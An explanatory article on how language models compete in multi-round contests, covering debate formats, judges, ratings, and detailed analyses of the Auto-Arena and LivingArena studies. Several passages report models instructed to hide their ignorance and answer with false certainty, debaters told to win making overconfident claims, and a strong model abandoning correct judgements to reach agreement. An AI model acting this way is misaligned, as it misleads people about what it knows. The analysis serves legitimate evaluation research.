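# How language models compete with and learn from each other in multi-round contests

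## What is a contest between language models, and how can a model adapt during one?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly adding a likely next word or part of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in following instructions. Because these models take text as input, one model's output can be given to another, and researchers have used this to set up contests between them. A contest is an exchange of several rounds in which models give competing answers and a judge may declare a winner. Researchers run contests mainly to rank models and to find mistakes that a person reading a single answer would miss. Some researchers have reported that models adapt during a contest by attacking an error the opponent has just made or by imitating the opponent's writing style. Whether this counts as learning depends partly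 on what a model can draw on during the contest.

### What each model reads at each turn

In an invented example, two models discuss how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. Model A answers 4 hours 35 minutes, which is an hour too long. Model B objects that A counted the hours from 9 to 13 but did not subtract one when working out the minutes. B then asks about a night train that leaves at 22:50 and arrives at 01:20, and A correctly answers 2 hours 30 minutes.

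| Turn | Writer | Text in the writer's context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A's instructions; the question |
| 2 | B | B's instructions; the question; A's answer |
| 3 | A | A's instructions; the question; A's own first answer; B's criticism and follow-up question |

The context is the text a model receives when it writes, including everything the opponent has written so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for software developers, compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of training text. The model itself retains nothing between turns. Each request to a model is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a similar guide, so the software that runs a contest has to resend the earlier messages every time. At turn 3, A therefore receives both its own first answer and B's objection as text.

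Many models also write private reasoning before they reply, and companies differ in how they handle that reasoning on later turns. Anthropic's interface removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, except for replies that call outside tools. A plan that Claude worked out privately at one turn is then missing at the next, unless it also appeared in the visible message. OpenAI's sample code adds the reasoning to the history. A strategy that seems to last several rounds may be a plan that stayed in the context, or one that the model worked out again each time.

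The designer of a contest also decides how much each side can read. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), models took turns setting each other questions. The questioner received the record of earlier questions, answers and grades, while the answerer received only the current question and so had no earlier text to adapt to. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) varied how much models could read. Three small models made numerical forecasts for 20 events linked to US inflation data, over two rounds. In one arrangement, a model could read what the others had already written in the same round. In another, it could read only what they had written in the previous round, and in a baseline it could read nothing from them.

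### Adaptation with fixed weights

Training a model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine which words it produces from a given context. The weights don't change during a contest. If a model does better at turn 3 than at turn 1, the cause must be the text in its context or chance, since models usually pick their words with some randomness. In-context adaptation is a change in a model's output caused by text in its context while its weights stay the same.

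In the research literature, one case of this has an older and narrower name, in-context learning. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, gives the standard example, in which a model translates a new English word after being given a few English words with their French translations in its prompt. How this works is still largely unknown, but *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It shows that running a transformer block, the repeated unit in most language models, with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights in one layer. The equivalent weight change is specific to that context, and the model's stored weights do not change.

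So "learning" has an accepted technical meaning for models with fixed weights, but it fits contests only loosely. An opponent's message is rarely a set of worked examples. It may contain a correction, a false claim, a new question or just a way of talking, and any of these can change the model's next reply without teaching it how to do anything.

The adaptation also ends with the conversation, unless someone keeps the text or trains on it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results from one request influence the next only if they are included in its prompt. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default and stored conversations for longer, so a developer can reopen an exchange and the model will continue from the old text, which is still adaptation to a context. Training, by contrast, changes what the model does in every later conversation. OpenAI states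 that it does not train on data sent through its developer interface without the customer's explicit consent, but some companies do train on data from users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. A developer could similarly train a model on the records of contests.

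### Three changes that reports call adapting

Reports of models "adapting" to an opponent describe at least three different kinds of change, and evidence that would establish one does little to establish the others.

Retargeting means choosing the next question or attack based on what the opponent just got wrong. B's question about the night train looks like an example, since it requires the same step that A had missed. But one such question is weak evidence, because a model that often asks about timetables will sometimes hit a weak spot by luck. It is stronger evidence if the questioner stays with a subject more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Chen and colleagues made this comparison in LivingArena and found that the next question stayed in the same broad subject area 20.2% of the time after a failure and 4.0% of the time after a correct answer.

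Uptake means taking over an opponent's style, argument or answer. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) provides a workable measure for style, although its models continued dialogues between people and did not compete with other models. Blevins and colleagues scored how closely each reply resembled the message just before it in length, function words, proper nouns and general vocabulary. Their length score is 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the two lengths, so a 60-word reply to a 40-word message scores 0.8. Because two messages from the same kind of conversation will be somewhat alike anyway, they compared each reply's score with the scores of an utterance drawn at random from the same collection and of the original human reply. The models' replies nearly always resembled the preceding message more than the random utterance did, and often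 more than the human reply did.

Uptake of an argument is harder to count. Zargari Marandi counted the turns in which a model named another and used one of the words "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". This rule is easy to reproduce, but it misses arguments a model borrows without saying so, and it counts open disagreement as uptake. For answers, researchers can compare what a model said before and after it read the other side. But a change may be a second-pass effect, which comes from being asked again and can occur without seeing anything from another model. In Zargari Marandi's study, the models' forecasts did not converge significantly more in either of the two arrangements described above than in a baseline where each model worked alone for both rounds. They did so only in a further arrangement, where a judge silenced the lowest-ranked model in the second round, and dropping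 a forecaster could by itself narrow the spread. To separate uptake from a second-pass effect, researchers need a matched control run with the same questions and the same number of turns, but with the other model's messages removed or replaced.

The last kind of change is in tone or confidence. A model may state its case more forcefully or hedge less as the rounds go on, while its answer stays the same. To measure this, a researcher can ask each model for a probability at every turn, or have readers rate the wording without knowing which round it came from. If a model's first message is already full of certainty, before the opponent has written anything, that certainty came from the instructions rather than the opponent. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found that debaters instructed to win typically made overconfident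 claims, which points to the effect of the rules at least as much as to a reaction to the other side.

### Debating to win and debating to agree

Today's contest formats come from projects with different aims. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game to help people judge answers too difficult for them to check. Two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The paper proposed training models by having them play this game, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sought more accurate answers by having several copies of a model read one another's solutions and revise their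 own. By 2024 debate had also become a way to rank models. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) had models argue opposite sides of set topics before a judge model, and *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had them criticise and question each other in three-round peer battles.

The meaning of a change of answer depends on which of these games the models are playing. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate over where to go on holiday, in which one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. If the first agent then says that Hawaii would be better still, it should lose, even if Hawaii is a good suggestion, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Their rules deliberately penalise changing an answer this way, though they concede that this is unnatural by the standards of human discussion, in which both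 sides learn as they go.

The version by Du and colleagues centers on revision. After the copies of a model answer independently, each one receives the others' solutions and is asked to use them as "additional advice" in an updated response. One example asks for the number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answered 225, then 560 after reading the other's working, and finally 595, the correct total, which the other copy had given from the start. It is impossible to tell from the record alone whether the first copy followed the argument, deferred to the other copy, or would have found its own mistake on another attempt.

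On arithmetic problems, three copies of a model debating for two rounds got 81.8% right. A single copy got 67.0%, or 72.1% when asked to criticise its own answer, so self-criticism alone accounts for only part of the gain. A majority vote among copies that did not interact got 69.0%. On grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0% and the majority vote 81.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

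Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 analysis of debate, define each format by what it rewards. Competitive debate rewards each debater for the probability that the judge picks its assigned answer, and consensus-seeking debate rewards the probability that the two debaters agree. They add a collaborative format, which rewards a message for the information it adds about the correct answer. When they paired a strong model with a weak one to look for errors in other models' work, the pair performed near the average of the two under consensus-seeking debate, because the strong model gave up correct judgements to reach agreement. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a similar distinction in theory, where debaters who share the aim of making few mistakes can count as a single learner, while opposed debaters each have their own objective.

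Much of the controlled evidence on uptake comes from cooperative debate, where the questions usually have known answers. Researchers can therefore tell whether a model's answers became more or less accurate, and they can repeat the run without the other models' messages for comparison. But a cooperative prompt asks the model to consider the others' views, so some of the change comes from following that instruction. A model told to defeat its opponent might change its answers much less. Results from cooperative debate therefore show how a model can use another model's text, but they are weaker evidence of how it will use that text when it is trying to win.

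### Judges and ratings

A contest without a checkable answer needs a judge, a model or person that reads the exchange and decides who did better. Moniri and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full transcript of each debate and asked it to weigh factors such as factual accuracy, rebuttal, persuasiveness and coherence. Every pair of models debated each topic twice with the roles reversed, in case one side was easier to argue or the judge favoured whoever spoke first or last. Three student volunteers who read 50 of the debates agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 of them. Swapping roles doesn't help when the judge can't check facts, and Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that with a weak judge, the winner may be the model that is better at seeming factual. Chen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work for LivingArena, note that model judges are also known to prefer longer answers, answers in a particular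 position and their own output. LivingArena used three judge models that took no part in the contest, and each questioner had to supply a reference answer for the judges to check.

Verdicts on single exchanges still have to become a ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the usual method, which they applied to a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Those models never respond to each other, but the same arithmetic serves for contests. A Bradley–Terry rating gives each model i a strength score s_i and sets

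P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

If one model has a score of 1.2 and another 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives the stronger model a 73% chance of winning, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would also give 73%, and equal scores give 50%. In practice, researchers start from recorded wins and losses and find the scores that make those results most probable. If two models meet 100 times and one wins 73, the best-fitting difference is ln(73/27), or about 1.

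With more than two models, the scores also predict the results of pairings that have never taken place. If one model stands 1 point above a second, and the second 1 point above a third, the formula gives the first an 88% chance of beating the third. The formula doesn't account for what happens inside an exchange, so if a model does unusually well against one particular opponent, this appears only as a gap between the predicted and actual results.

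## What did the first report of competitive and learning behaviour observe?

Zhao and colleagues first claimed that language models attack each other's weak points and learn from each other during a contest in their paper on Auto-Arena, a system for ranking chat models without human voters. They released it in 2024 and published the final version at a leading conference on language processing in July 2025. Most of the paper concerns whether Auto-Arena ranks models as human voters do. While reading the exchanges, the team also noticed one model following up an opponent's mistake with a similar problem, and another adopting its opponent's way of speaking. They presented these cases as signs of strategy and learning. They also cite earlier case studies of models in simulated competition, so the idea of strategic models was not entirely new.

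### The rules of a peer battle

A language model called the examiner writes the question that starts each battle. In a blog post about the project, *Auto Arena of LLMs*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues name GPT-4-0409, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, as the examiner. It writes five questions in each of eight categories, so two models meet in 40 battles. The categories are writing, role-play, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities. The examiner receives a sample question for each category and instructions to write varied, difficult questions that a real user might ask. GPT-4 also competes in the tournament, and writing the questions could give it an advantage, so the team doesn't tell the examiner that it will take part and doesn't restrict it to questions it can answer.

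The two competitors, randomly labelled A and B, can think in private, answer a question, criticise the opponent's answers, or ask a follow-up question that the opponent might fail. The instructions for each turn specify which of the three public actions the model must take, so it can decide whether to think first and what to attack, but not whether to attack.

| Turn | Round | Writer | Task | Word limit |
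|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Answers the examiner's question | 300 |
| 2 | 1 | B | Criticises A's answer and asks a follow-up question | 300 |
| 3 | 1 | A | Answers B's follow-up question | 300 |
| 4 | 2 | B | Answers the examiner's question | 300 |
| 5 | 2 | A | Criticises B's answer and asks a follow-up question | 300 |
| 6 | 2 | B | Answers A's follow-up question | 300 |
| 7 | 3 | A | Criticises B's earlier answers and asks another question | 300 |
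| 8 | 3 | B | Answers it, then criticises A and asks another question | 600 |
| 9 | 3 | A | Answers B's question | 300 |

On this description, A writes five messages and B four, although Zhao and colleagues say each writes four. Because B has a double turn, both models end up with three answers, two criticisms, two follow-up questions and 1,500 words. The team modelled the format on Lincoln–Douglas debate, a one-on-one format used in American school competitions. Unlike human debaters, who argue for or against a set proposition, the models have no assigned sides, so both can give the same correct answer and still compete to explain it better.

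Each model can read the whole exchange apart from the other's private thoughts. The software labels each new message as the opponent's response and adds no feedback on how well it was received. The judges read the battle only when it is over, so a model never finds out which of its moves worked. It is unclear whether B sees A's answer to the examiner's question before giving its own. *Auto Arena of LLMs* (2024), an early version of the paper by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, states that B answers at turn 4 without seeing A's response. But it also states that both models see the full history, and B has already criticised A's response by then. The 2025 version omits the remark that B answers without seeing A's response. If B does see it, A's answer may influence B's first answer.

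To offset the judges' preference for longer answers, the software cuts off responses at 300 words, or at 400 for writing, role-play, coding and humanities questions. Private thinking counts towards the limit, so a model that plans at length has less room for its answer.

Both models start with the same instructions, which describe the model as a helpful assistant that gives accurate, concise answers. The instructions then say that it is competing against another chatbot before a committee that will consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. When a model writes the follow-up question, it is instructed to "Target your opponent's weaknesses" with a question the opponent could fail to answer, and to concentrate on variations of the opponent's previous response or the reasons behind it.

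The committee consists of the five highest-ranked models at the time, excluding the two competitors and any model from the same family as either. Before a ranking exists, the judges are chosen by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each judge reads the entire battle, gives reasons and votes for one of the competitors or a tie. For mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, the best-performing judge also supplies a reference answer. The judges then read one another's verdicts and vote again, and the majority of these second votes decides the battle.

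Two judges picked at random agreed 53% of the time before this discussion and 64% of the time after it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some judges found the others' arguments convincing. But they didn't compare these results with those of judges who voted twice without a discussion, and some judges may have switched to the majority's verdict without being persuaded by its reasons.

### From LETTER to BANANA

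The best-known of the published battles starts with the question of how many different ways the letters of the word LETTER can be arranged. The contestants are Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Claude-3-Haiku, the cheapest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models. Yi-34B miscounts the repeated letters and miscalculates the factorials. Claude-3-Haiku points out both errors and asks about the word BANANA, which Yi-34B also gets wrong.

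The factorial of a number, written with an exclamation mark, is the product of all the whole numbers up to it. Six different letters can stand in 6! = 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. But LETTER has two Es and two Ts, and exchanging the two Es, or the two Ts, leaves the word looking the same. The 720 orders therefore include each distinct arrangement 2! × 2! = 4 times, and the correct answer is

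6! / (2! × 2!) = 720 / 4 = 180.

BANANA also has six letters, but three are As and two are Ns. Each distinct arrangement now appears 3! × 2! = 12 times among the 720, which gives

6! / (3! × 2!) = 720 / 12 = 60.

The new question requires counting the repeated letters and working out the factorials, the two steps Yi-34B has just got wrong. It is slightly harder because one letter occurs three times. Someone who counts only two of the three As will get 720 / 4 = 180, which is correct for LETTER but three times the correct answer for BANANA.

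The follow-up fits the errors closely, but Claude-3-Haiku may not have chosen it because of them. Its instructions were to give a variation on the previous response, and BANANA is a common example in lessons on this kind of counting. Claude-3-Haiku might well have offered it after a correct answer too. We can't tell from one battle, which contains only the question that followed the mistake.

The criticism is better evidence that Claude-3-Haiku responded to what its opponent wrote. Claude-3-Haiku identified two particular mistakes, which it could do only by working through Yi-34B's text, whereas a standard complaint about unclear reasoning would suit almost any answer. That is a real ability, but a model could have it without any plan for winning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models "efficiently understand the rules of the competitive environment" and design strategies to win. But the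 models were given the rules and told to criticise and to look for a question the opponent would fail, so Claude-3-Haiku's own contribution was to find the errors and choose a word.

Yi-34B's second failure is harder to interpret because the two versions of the paper describe it differently. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the model made the same mistake as before. In 2025, they wrote only that it still miscalculated factorials, so it is unclear whether it counted the letters correctly the second time. They also wrote in the 2024 version that the judge then found A to be the better assistant, which would mean that the model with two wrong answers won. They almost certainly meant B. The sentence about the judge also appears in the blog post, but not in the 2025 paper.

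### The change of style in a role-play

The evidence for learning comes from a role-play question put to Claude-3-Haiku and Cohere's Command R+. Claude-3-Haiku at first answered plainly, while Command R+ answered in a style of speech that suited the role. In later rounds, Claude-3-Haiku used that style too. Zhao and colleagues stress that it did so "without any explicit instructions", and they conclude that models can improve by learning from an opponent even while competing with it.

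This is more surprising than the attack on Yi-34B, because the rules require models to criticise their opponents and ask difficult questions, but not to imitate them. If anything, the instruction to look for weaknesses discourages imitation.

The examiner's question, however, probably called for a style like this. For role-play, the examiner is told to propose a scenario in which the chatbot mimics a particular role or person. In the sample question, the model has to pretend to be Elon Musk and "Speak like Elon Musk as much as possible". The roles in two of the examiner's generated questions are a 19th-century British detective and a Michelin-starred chef. Claude-3-Haiku therefore had a request to play a role in its context from the start, and Zhao and colleagues describe the new style as a better match for the role-play instructions. The model may have copied Command R+, or it may have started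 following an instruction that it had neglected in its first answer.

Command R+ could also have prompted the change without setting an example. At turn 2 it had to criticise Claude-3-Haiku's answer, and an obvious criticism would have been that the answer didn't sound like the character. If it did say this, Claude-3-Haiku was still learning from its opponent, but by acting on a criticism instead of copying a style. A follow-up question addressed to the character could have had a similar effect, since it invites a reply in character.

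The order of turns limits how much Claude-3-Haiku could have copied from Command R+. Command R+ doesn't answer the examiner's question until turn 4, and by then Claude-3-Haiku has given two of its three answers. After that, Claude-3-Haiku criticises and asks questions at turns 5 and 7 and gives its last answer at turn 9. If the new style was already there at turn 3, it can't have come from Command R+'s answer, though it could have come from the wording of Command R+'s criticism or follow-up question. The published description places Command R+'s answer in the first round, which doesn't fit the protocol, so it presumably refers to each model's first answer.

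A matched control, with Command R+'s messages rewritten in a plain style, would help show whether Claude-3-Haiku needed an example to write in character. Scoring each answer separately would also help, because the committee gives one verdict on the whole battle. The claim that Claude-3-Haiku improved is based on the researchers' judgement that its later messages suited the question better. That judgement is plausible for a role-play, where sounding like the character is part of the task, but it doesn't show whether the content improved.

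### A tie that became a win

In the third published battle, Claude-3-Haiku, again as A, faces GPT-4-Turbo on a mathematics question about infinite series (sums with endlessly many terms). Both answer correctly at first. In a separate run, the judges read only these first answers and call a tie, but after reading the whole battle they prefer GPT-4-Turbo, which explains the theory behind its answer more fully. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that a battle pushes models to their limits and makes differences between them visible.

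The judges changed their verdict here, but this doesn't mean that either model changed. GPT-4-Turbo may have been better at series from the start, and the follow-up questions revealed this, just as asking two students to explain the same correct answer can show that one understands it better.

GPT-4-Turbo also usually beat Claude-3-Haiku at mathematics. To check whether an examiner model had an advantage on its own questions, Zhao and colleagues had each model write 30 mathematics questions, then had the two battle over both sets. GPT-4-Turbo won 80% of the time on its own questions and 77% on Claude-3-Haiku's. It was therefore likely to win the battle on infinite series whatever happened during the exchange.

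The effect of the extra rounds on the verdict is also unclear. The judges had instructions to prefer direct answers and, if the models did equally well, to choose the shorter one. They still favoured the more elaborate explanation, perhaps because it was more informative or because they kept some preference for fuller answers despite the instructions. By then they had also read each model's criticisms of the other. Across the tournament, leaving out the battles made the ranking agree less well with human votes. This suggests that longer exchanges are useful, but it does not show whether models adapt in them.

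### What three transcripts can support

In the 2025 tournament, nine models each met about four opponents, and each pair that met fought 40 battles, for a total of roughly 700. Adding six more models to the ranking, each against four opponents, required another 960. The published cases show that particular exchanges took place, but not how common they were. Follow-ups that, unlike BANANA, missed the opponent's weak point may have been common or rare.

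None of the paper's ten appendices contains a count of attacks or imitation. They cover the prompts, sample questions, overlap with text already on the web, comparisons with real users' questions, the check for favouritism by the examiner, scores by category, agreement between judges, a Chinese-language tournament, the choice of models, and costs. Zhao and colleagues measured almost every other part of their system, including whether two volunteers could tell its mathematics questions from real ones. They note in the blog post that the full debates and judgments are on the project's website, so they could have counted attacks and imitation too.

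Claude-3-Haiku also appears in all three cases. It attacks Yi-34B, picks up the style of Command R+ and loses to GPT-4-Turbo. Both behaviours behind the claim therefore belong to one small model from early 2024. They might be typical of language models at the time, or reflect how Anthropic trained this one to respond to instructions and conversational tone.

The claim that models compete and learn from their opponents became more prominent between versions, even though the cases stayed the same. The early abstract doesn't mention learning from opponents, and the introduction refers only to "self-improvement and competitive actions". The 2025 abstract includes the claim, and the paper lists these behaviours among its main contributions. One heading used to say that models can display competitive behaviour and now says they can "Skillfully Attack the Opponents". The limitations section covers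 the artificial mix of questions, the restriction to two players and the biases of model judges, but not the evidence for these behaviours.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest, as an idea for later work, that interaction between models could become "a promising future paradigm of learning". This could mean that models give better answers within a conversation, as in the cooperative debates of Du and colleagues, or that training on the records of contests produces lasting improvement, but Auto-Arena tests neither possibility.

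The LETTER battle comes closest to a test of learning within a conversation. Yi-34B's context contained a correct diagnosis of both its errors, and the next question required the same method, so a model that had learned from its opponent should have answered 60.

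## Do models choose their attacks by what the opponent gets wrong?

Unlike the BANANA transcript, the LivingArena tournament allows a comparison of what questioners did after failures and after correct answers. Chen and colleagues had ten models question each other for 3,600 rounds. A questioner was about five times as likely to stay in the same subject area after its opponent failed as after its opponent answered correctly. The questioners responded to results, but they had instructions to do so, and much of the difference comes from how readily they dropped a subject after a correct answer.

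### The rules of a match

In a LivingArena match, one model asks and the other answers for ten rounds. After reading the record of the match so far, the questioner submits a question with a reference answer and a procedure for checking it. It also picks one of six subjects: mathematics, code, natural science, humanities and social science, language, or logic.

The answerer sees a question only if the three outside judges, Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.2, all agree that it has a single objective answer and that the reference answer is right. The judges then grade the answerer's reply by majority vote, and the result goes into the questioner's record. The record starts empty in every match, so a questioner that meets the same opponent again has no record of their earlier matches.

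The answerer's instructions give it a "hidden objective" of not revealing the limits of its knowledge. When it doesn't know an answer, it must guess and sound certain. A confident wrong answer in these transcripts is therefore not evidence that the model decided by itself to hide its ignorance. The instruction also makes the answerer's weak spots harder for the questioner to find, because an answerer that never hedges gives few clues to them beyond the grades.

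A correct answer earns the answerer one point. A wrong answer, or hit, earns the questioner up to one point, and a rejected question costs the questioner one. During the first eight rounds, the first two hits in a subject count 1 each, the third counts 0.5 and any further hits count 0.2. Rounds 9 and 10 are bonus rounds in which every hit counts 1. In this invented match, the questioner keeps returning to mathematics:

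| Round | Subject | Result | Questioner | Answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics | Wrong answer | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Natural science | Correct answer | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | Mathematics | Wrong answer | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | Logic | Judges reject the question | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | Mathematics | Wrong answer | +0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | Code | Correct answer | 0 | +1 |
| 7 | Mathematics | Wrong answer | +0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | Language | Correct answer | 0 | +1 |
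| 9 (bonus) | Mathematics | Wrong answer | +1 | 0 |
| 10 (bonus) | Humanities | Correct answer | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | | 2.7 | 4 |

Without the discount, the five hits in mathematics would have earned 5 points instead of 3.7. The models then swap roles, and whichever has more points over the two matches wins the game. The penalty for a rejected question moves the score one point in the opponent's favour, as does a correct answer, so a model trying only to win would lose nothing by asking hard questions that might be invalid.

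The ten models form 45 pairs. Each pair played four games of two matches, which makes 360 matches of ten rounds.

### After a failure and after a correct answer

A questioner choosing at random among the six subjects would stay in the same one 16.7% of the time. In the main tournament, questioners stayed 20.2% of the time after a hit, which is only slightly more than chance. They stayed 4.0% of the time after a correct answer, which shows that they avoided subjects the opponent had handled well.

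The die may be the wrong standard, however, because the questioners had instructions to prioritize subjects in which the opponent had not yet shown a weakness. A model working through a list of subjects would almost never ask about the same one twice in a row, so doing so after one in five failures would be a clear departure from its plan. But the instructions also recommended testing a suspected weakness from different angles, which allowed for such departures.

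The scoring rule also discourages repeated attacks, though its discount for them hardly ever applied. Each model asked 360 questions. The models' average scores and published rates of hits and rejections imply that only about two of some 358 hits in the tournament earned less than a full point. Hits were rare enough that questioners seldom got a third in one subject, but they also knew about the discount and may have switched subjects early to avoid it. If so, 20.2% understates how often they would return to a weak subject without the discount.

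Chen and colleagues also tested whether the combative wording of the instructions was responsible by removing the running score, the language about attacking weaknesses and the demand for ever harder questions. They kept the task, the record of the match and the scoring rule.

| Condition | Same subject after a failure | Same subject after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main tournament | 20.2% | 4.0% |
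| Separate run, full instructions | 24.7% | 3.5% |
| Separate run, reduced instructions | 35.6% | 11.4% |
| Random choice among six subjects | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Without the strategic wording, questioners returned more often to subjects the opponent had failed, and did so about twice as often as the die. The wording had evidently been steering them to new subjects. This is better evidence of retargeting than the main result because it is harder to explain as following instructions. It still doesn't show what models do unprompted, since the questioners knew that a wrong answer earned a point and that a second one in the same subject earned another.

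With the extra persistence, the hit rate rose only from 7.4% to 8.0% of questions. Choosing the subject also had little effect on the final standings. When Chen and colleagues held six tournaments with one fixed subject each, so that no questioner could switch to an opponent's weak subject, no model's overall rank changed by more than one place.

The percentages also combine all ten questioners, and three of them, GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash, scored about three-fifths of the hits. If these three tended to repeat subjects whatever the answer, repeats would be more common after failures even if no model was reacting to them. Comparing how often each questioner repeated a subject after failures and after correct answers would test this, but the published breakdown by model shows only how well questions did in a subject where the questioner had already scored a hit.

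Those samples are small. GPT-5.5 scored with 14 of 25 such questions (95% confidence interval 37% to 73%), and Claude Opus 4.6 scored with neither of its two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored with only four of 20. It asked almost as many as GPT-5.5 despite having a third as many hits to follow up, so a model can evidently return readily to a weak subject without having a good question to ask about it.

A question's subject is a coarse measure of retargeting. A probability question after a mistake in geometry counts as a return to mathematics, just as BANANA would after LETTER. A questioner could produce the whole pattern without understanding the mistake, by staying on a subject after a wrong answer and changing it after a right one. To test whether questioners target the mistake itself, readers would have to compare each follow-up with the step the opponent got wrong.

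Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, varied how much of the record questioners could see in an earlier contest. Models wrote short Python programs and challenged the others to predict the output, which the software could check by running the code. Four models played under five conditions, from seeing nothing of earlier rounds to seeing every question and every model's scores. The final rankings barely changed between conditions. Models that could see scores did adjust the difficulty of their questions, but Gould and colleagues conclude that they made only "limited use" of the information.

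In another game with six models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote questions that their rivals found progressively harder. Each model saw only its own scores on its own questions and had instructions to aim for 60 to 80%, so it was adjusting to its own ability rather than retargeting based on its rivals' mistakes.

SKATE is only a rough substitute for the control missing from LivingArena. Each question went to all players at once, so a model had no single opponent to target, and the software rejected questions too similar to ones the model had already asked. The four models in the comparison are also much less capable than those in LivingArena. SKATE's results do show that a model can have an opponent's failures in its context and make little use of them. Running LivingArena with the answers and grades hidden would show how much its questioners gain from seeing them.

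### Do the weaknesses last?

A wrong answer may reflect a weakness in the subject or just one difficult question. To tell which, Chen and colleagues used the first two of the four games to find subjects in which an answerer had failed, then looked at its answers to new questions in the last two. With the same questioner, answerers failed 31.4% of questions in the subjects where they had failed before and 7.1% in the others. With a different questioner, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%.

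This recurrence is evidence of a lasting weakness in the answerer, whereas retargeting shows signs of the questioner adapting. The answerer had no record to adapt to, and the questioner no longer had its record of the first two games. The rate was higher with the same questioner, which suggests that each model tends to ask certain kinds of question, and that an opponent that fails one kind tends to fail it again.

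The recurrence figures don't establish that the weaknesses are specific to a subject. A model that does badly in every subject will fail in both halves of the experiment. Its results will make up much of the group with earlier failures, while those of a model like GPT-5.5, which answered 98.6% of its questions correctly, will mostly fall in the comparison group. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the only contestants with reasoning set to "none" or "minimal", answered only 66.6% and 64.7% correctly and together gave more than half of the tournament's wrong answers.

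Some subjects are also harder for all models. In the fixed-subject tournaments, 12.4% of mathematics questions produced a failure, compared with 1.4% of questions in humanities and social science. A model with a particular blind spot would do worse in one subject than we would predict from both its results in other subjects and other models' results in that subject.

Both sets of results depend on the three judges, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done a systematic audit with experts or software tools. When grading, the judges assume the reference answer is correct, so if they accepted a wrong one earlier, a correct reply can count as a failure. Even a low error rate would matter, because failures are uncommon. The judges admitted roughly 3,000 questions, and answerers failed about 360 of them. If 3% of the admitted questions had wrong reference answers, up to 90 failures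 could be false, a quarter of all failures.

Requiring all three judges to agree offers less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for judges of similar accuracy making independent errors. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes to which a panel is equivalent as

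n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and the measured correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. Three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

LivingArena's judges checked worked solutions instead of choosing labels, so Kohli's error rate can't be applied to them directly. False failures would weaken the recurrence results more than the retargeting results, because a questioner that pursues a mistake its opponent never made has still responded to the record, even though the weakness doesn't exist.

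### Answering well and asking well

After a model finds a subject its opponent is weak in, it still has to write a sound question about it. In a selection of the LivingArena results, some models that answer questions well are surprisingly poor at writing sound ones.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Own questions that produced a failure | Own questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6% | 23.1% | 9.7% |
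| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.6% | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.4% | 20.0% | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 4.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.7% | 8.6% | 17.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 91.3% of the questions it was asked, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote, the highest rate in the tournament. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the second most accurate answerer but rarely wrote a question that its opponents failed to answer correctly. Overall, models that ranked higher at answering also tended to rank higher at asking, with a correlation of 0.758 between the two rankings. The comparison slightly favors the best questioners, because no model has to answer its own questions.

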